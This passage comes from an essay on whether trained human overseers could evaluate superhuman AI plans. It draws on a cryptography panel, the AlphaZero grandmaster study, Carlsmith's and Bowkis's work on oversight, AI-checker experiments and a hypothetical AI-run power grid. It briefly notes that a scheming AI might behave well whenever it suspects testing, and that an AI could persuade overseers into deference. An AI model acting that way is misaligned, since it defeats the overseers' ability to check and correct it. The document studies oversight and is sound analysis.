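Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several cryptographers. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes their group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. They judged in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking either of the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack improves compared with older attacks as each structured part of the grid gets larger,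 but both standards keep these parts at a fixed size of 256 and gain security by adding more of them. At that size, the new attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for it to break the smallest version.

The panel could reach its main conclusions without discovering the algorithm, but its members had to know how the standards work and how much computation an attack takes at the sizes people use. They also used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the computation it needs, so part of their assessment relied on the kind of adviser they were assessing. Even an enormous error in the estimate wouldn't make the attack practical, which makes this reliance less of a worry.

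The panel expects other researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems, because much smaller quantum computers would break the older ones. It also recommended choosing the highest security level that each application allows, combining systems based on different mathematics, and developing more alternatives. To make these recommendations, the panel had to judge the chance of a future discovery against the harm from delay, since no known theorem settles the question.

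Someone also had to compare the formal statements with the papers. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points readers to Anthropic's published list of differences between the two. Only someone who can read both can judge which differences matter.

A bank's security manager who had spent years talking with cryptographers might have thought to ask the crucial question herself, whether the standards grow in the way the attack exploits, much as Collins asked Barish whether the prototype had used power recycling. She would still have needed a cryptographer to estimate the cost of the attack on her own systems. If the cryptographer had also assured her that nobody would find a better attack before the bank could replace them, she would have had no way to check that claim.

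## Whether taught overseers could approve a superhuman plan

The bank's security manager could learn to ask a good question about the lattice attack because cryptographers already understood the field and could talk to her about it. Anyone who trains overseers for superhuman plans is hoping for something similar. The argument for training them needs five premises:

1. Some people already speak the language of the plan's field and can teach it.
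2. An overseer can become fluent before the decision is due, and can stay fluent.
3. A fluent overseer can tell a good plan from a bad one.
4. An overseer can learn whom in the field to believe.
5. The overseer's teacher is not the AI system that made the plan.

If all five are true, a taught overseer could have good reason to approve or reject a superhuman plan. All five were roughly true of Collins among the physicists, though nothing depended on his verdicts. Each is doubtful when the plan is superhuman.

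### A language with no other speakers

Outsiders learn a field's language from its practitioners, and with a superhuman plan the only practitioner may be the AI system that made it. No group of people will have tried the plan's methods, argued about them and learned which objections are unfounded. An overseer who spent ten years at conferences could learn only what people thought about the problem before the plan existed.

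How much this matters depends on what is new about the plan. Some plans, such as a timetable for every train in Europe, would combine familiar steps in ways no person could work out. Railway staff could still teach an overseer what each step means. Other plans might depend on ideas that no human has. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI agents doing alignment research might use concepts unlike any human ones, or rules of thumb learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. Only the AI system could teach those, and it might not be able to put a rule of thumb into words.

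Bowkis and colleagues expect people to gradually lose their understanding of the research. At first, agents write code and run experiments while people choose the goals and decide what the evidence shows. Later, the agents propose their own research methods and write the safety assessments, using increasingly unfamiliar concepts. People would then be like a funding body reading reports on the research it paid for. An overseer who started early might keep up for a while by learning each new idea as it appeared, if people can learn an AI system's ideas at all.

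### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A study of chess suggests that people can learn some of the ideas a superhuman program uses. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero used but people did not. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

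When AlphaZero evaluates a position, it computes thousands of internal numbers. The researchers treated an idea as a pattern in those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had searched and rejected. They looked for the simplest pattern that was consistently stronger in the chosen line. They then checked whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the idea from example positions and use it in new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because the patterns did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, leaving fewer than two in every hundred original candidates.

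Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody explained the ideas to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| *All four* | *13 of 52 (25%)* | *24 of 51 (47%)* |

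In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's bishop went to the same square, but first made a detour that provoked Black into advancing a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces a few moves later. Without the detour, White would have been losing.

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four players, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Even after the lesson, the players missed more than half the puzzles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that they often mentioned AlphaZero's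 move but did not choose it.

The players were also among the best in the world at a game that people have studied for centuries. Someone who could only talk about chess would have started at a much lower level. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games. An overseer who learned in the same way to agree with an AI planner would be less likely to catch its mistakes.

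### Learning in time and staying in practice

Collins spent about ten years among the physicists. An overseer may have much less time, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. If AI systems greatly speed up AI development, people may have to make those systems safe very quickly, and human researchers are slow and scarce. An organisation could train overseers years ahead in fields where it expects to need them, such as medicine or electricity supply, but not in a method that AI systems have not yet invented.

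Collins found that people lose fluency when they lose contact with practitioners, and practitioners can lose their skills if an AI system takes over the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. Better AI could make this worse, because people will hand over more of the work and get less practice.

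The article's strongest evidence concerns a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine that is usually right. It cites flight-simulator studies in which error rates reached about 55%, even though the pilots had the information to catch the error. Those pilots knew how to fly, so the studies show that skilled people fail to check, not that they have lost their skill. The article recommends regular practice without the AI system, as pilots practise without the autopilot. This should help people keep the skills they have, but they can't practise a method that only an AI system can use.

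Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation delayed the rules for one large group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but left the oversight duties unchanged. The World Economic Forum article objects that a law can guarantee that someone can intervene, but not that they can tell when they should.

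### What fluency lets people judge

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In some work, a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text, shows whether a change was an improvement. In ordinary science, people have to interpret the results, but experiments and mathematics can correct them. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for making AI safe, people can check the work only by thinking and arguing. These categories do not depend on how hard the ideas are to produce. Einstein needed deep conceptual insight to arrive at relativity, but physicists could test its predictions.

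Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds of work because people have evaluated them well in the past. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements last for generations. Fluency should help most in ordinary science, by letting an overseer ask whether an experiment was a fair test and what else could explain the result. In conceptual research, it would let the overseer follow a dispute that the best practitioners have been unable to settle.

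Carlsmith is optimistic about checking research at the level of the best human experts, which he thinks is much easier than checking superhuman research. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they could divide up the task and listen to AI debates. He suggests that human string theorists might have as much trouble evaluating superhuman string theory.

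Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people consistently misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model shows about a much larger one. They think carefully selecting and training judges will probably not be enough, because human judgement has fundamental limits. They don't support this with an experiment on training, but they propose experiments that could test it, in which non-experts would be given different kinds of help to judge work that experts can mark. Researchers could include a group who had learned the field's language.

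Voudouris and colleagues hope that the cognitive and social sciences can help keep human supervision reliable as AI systems surpass unaided human expertise. Their list of bottlenecks includes limited expertise, biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, and limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise. A course in a field's language would mainly address the first. Marie Buhl and Geoffrey Irving worked on both papers, so the difference between them is probably one of emphasis.

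### Combining people with an AI checker

People can sometimes improve the results of an AI system that is more accurate than they are. Bridgers and colleagues asked people and an AI checker to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts to measure its confidence. When no more than 62% of the verdicts matched, they replaced the checker's answer with a majority vote of people. On those 280 sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. This raised accuracy across all the sentences to 89.3%.

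Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could see web pages and quotations the checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. When they saw the reasoning and verdict too, they did better on sentences the checker had judged correctly and worse on those it had misjudged, with no reliable gain overall.

After more practice, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time. The web pages and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The improvement with practice is encouraging for anyone training overseers, although some of it could have come from weaker participants dropping out.

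Skilled human raters had supplied the correct answers, so people could answer these questions. The method also sends people only the cases where the AI checker is unsure. If the checker were confidently wrong about a superhuman plan, people would never see the mistake.

### Specialists who only rule things out

A superhuman plan may involve more specialties than any one person knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, proposes asking specialists only which answers are wrong. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can rule out heart disease.

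Such answers can be enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI system is right, it never gives the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it gives that answer a third of the time. With K options,

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × m

where m is the share of questions on which the AI system gives the ruled-out answer. If it does so on 10% of four-option questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. This estimate is noisier than ordinary marking and would need nearly four times as many questions to be as precise.

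The formula works only if specialists choose at random which wrong option to rule out. In practice they may rule out the most obviously wrong one, which a good AI system would rarely pick, so the formula would overstate the system's accuracy. It also gives an average over many questions, whereas an overseer has to judge one plan. If a specialist finds a fatal flaw, the overseer has good reason to reject the plan. But if no specialist finds a flaw, the plan may still fail because of something that none of them was responsible for checking.

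### Whom to believe, and whom to learn from

An overseer who regularly meets human specialists can learn over several years whose warnings to take seriously. An overseer of an AI system needs to know when to trust it. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. For example, someone can judge a string theory textbook by examining its contents or by finding out who wrote it and how. People usually do some of both, and rely more on the process when they can't judge the contents.

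People often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system. Researchers can study how the system behaves on tasks they can check, or examine its internal workings, and then predict how it will behave on tasks they can't check. This is a reasonable substitute for knowing a colleague, but it may not last, because a developer can replace the system before its overseers know it well. A scheming system could also behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

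The AI system that made a plan would be a convenient teacher, since it knows the plan and can answer as many questions as people ask. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety research, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. A teacher also decides what to leave out, and a student may not know enough to notice. A second AI system might be a better teacher, but it might share the planner's mistakes if it had similar training.

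An overseer could learn the established parts of a field from people and ask the AI system only for evidence that others can check, which Bridgers and colleagues found was the kind of help that worked best. But if only the system that made the plan understands the new part of it, the overseer must either learn that part from the system or approve the plan without understanding it.

### An AI plan for a national power grid

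Suppose an AI system proposes to take over the minute-by-minute running of a country's power grid. It would replace most of the gas-fired power stations that now provide a reserve with batteries. It would also switch millions of car chargers and heat pumps on and off, following a rule that no engineer has used. The plan depends on five claims, and the table shows who could settle each one before the plan starts.

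| Claim | Novice | Interactional expert | Practising engineer | Machine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-year trial in one region had fewer power cuts than the year before | Yes, from public records | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the records |
| Next year's schedule overloads no line, even if any one line or power station fails | No | No | Only with a computer | Yes, if its model of the grid is right |
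| Engineers already accept the plan's procedure for restarting the grid after a total blackout | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The batteries can respond fast enough to replace the gas-fired stations | No | No, but can ask useful questions | Yes, by testing them | Only in a simulation |
| The new switching rule will not cause a blackout in conditions the grid has never met | No | No | No | No |

A novice can count the power cuts but may not realise how little the trial proves. An interactional expert might ask whether the region stayed connected to its neighbours during the trial. When a power station fails, the heavy turbines in other stations keep spinning and slow the fall in the grid's frequency, which gives other supplies time to respond. If turbines in the neighbouring regions were doing this, the trial did not test whether the batteries could keep the grid stable without them.

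Checking the claim about overloaded lines by hand would take too much work. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so a grid with 2,000 lines and power stations that might fail would need about 35 million calculations. A computer can do them all, but an engineer has to confirm that the model matches the real grid.

The restart claim is about what engineers accept, so someone who knows how engineers talk, and which of them have experience of restarting a grid, can check it without being able to restart one themselves. To settle the battery claim, an engineer would need to cut off a supply deliberately, measure how quickly the batteries respond and judge whether the margin is safe.

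Nobody can settle the claim about the switching rule in advance. A simulation covers only the conditions someone thought to include, and a formal proof would apply only to a model of the grid. Millions of devices following the same rule might all react at once in a way the model leaves out. Engineers know how grids have failed under other rules, which would help them look for problems but would not show that they had found them all.

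An overseer can reject the plan if any one of the five claims is false, but needs all of them to be true to approve it. The overseer could ask for a smaller plan that uses the switching rule in one town, with operators who can disconnect it within seconds. Engineers could test the disconnection and limit the damage if the rule failed. A year without trouble would still give little evidence of how the rule performs in rare conditions.

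The table also assumes that the country still has practising engineers. If the AI system ran the grid for twenty years, many of the engineers who knew how to run it themselves would have retired. Their successors might not be able to test the batteries or restart the grid by hand, and a new overseer would have fewer people to learn the language from.
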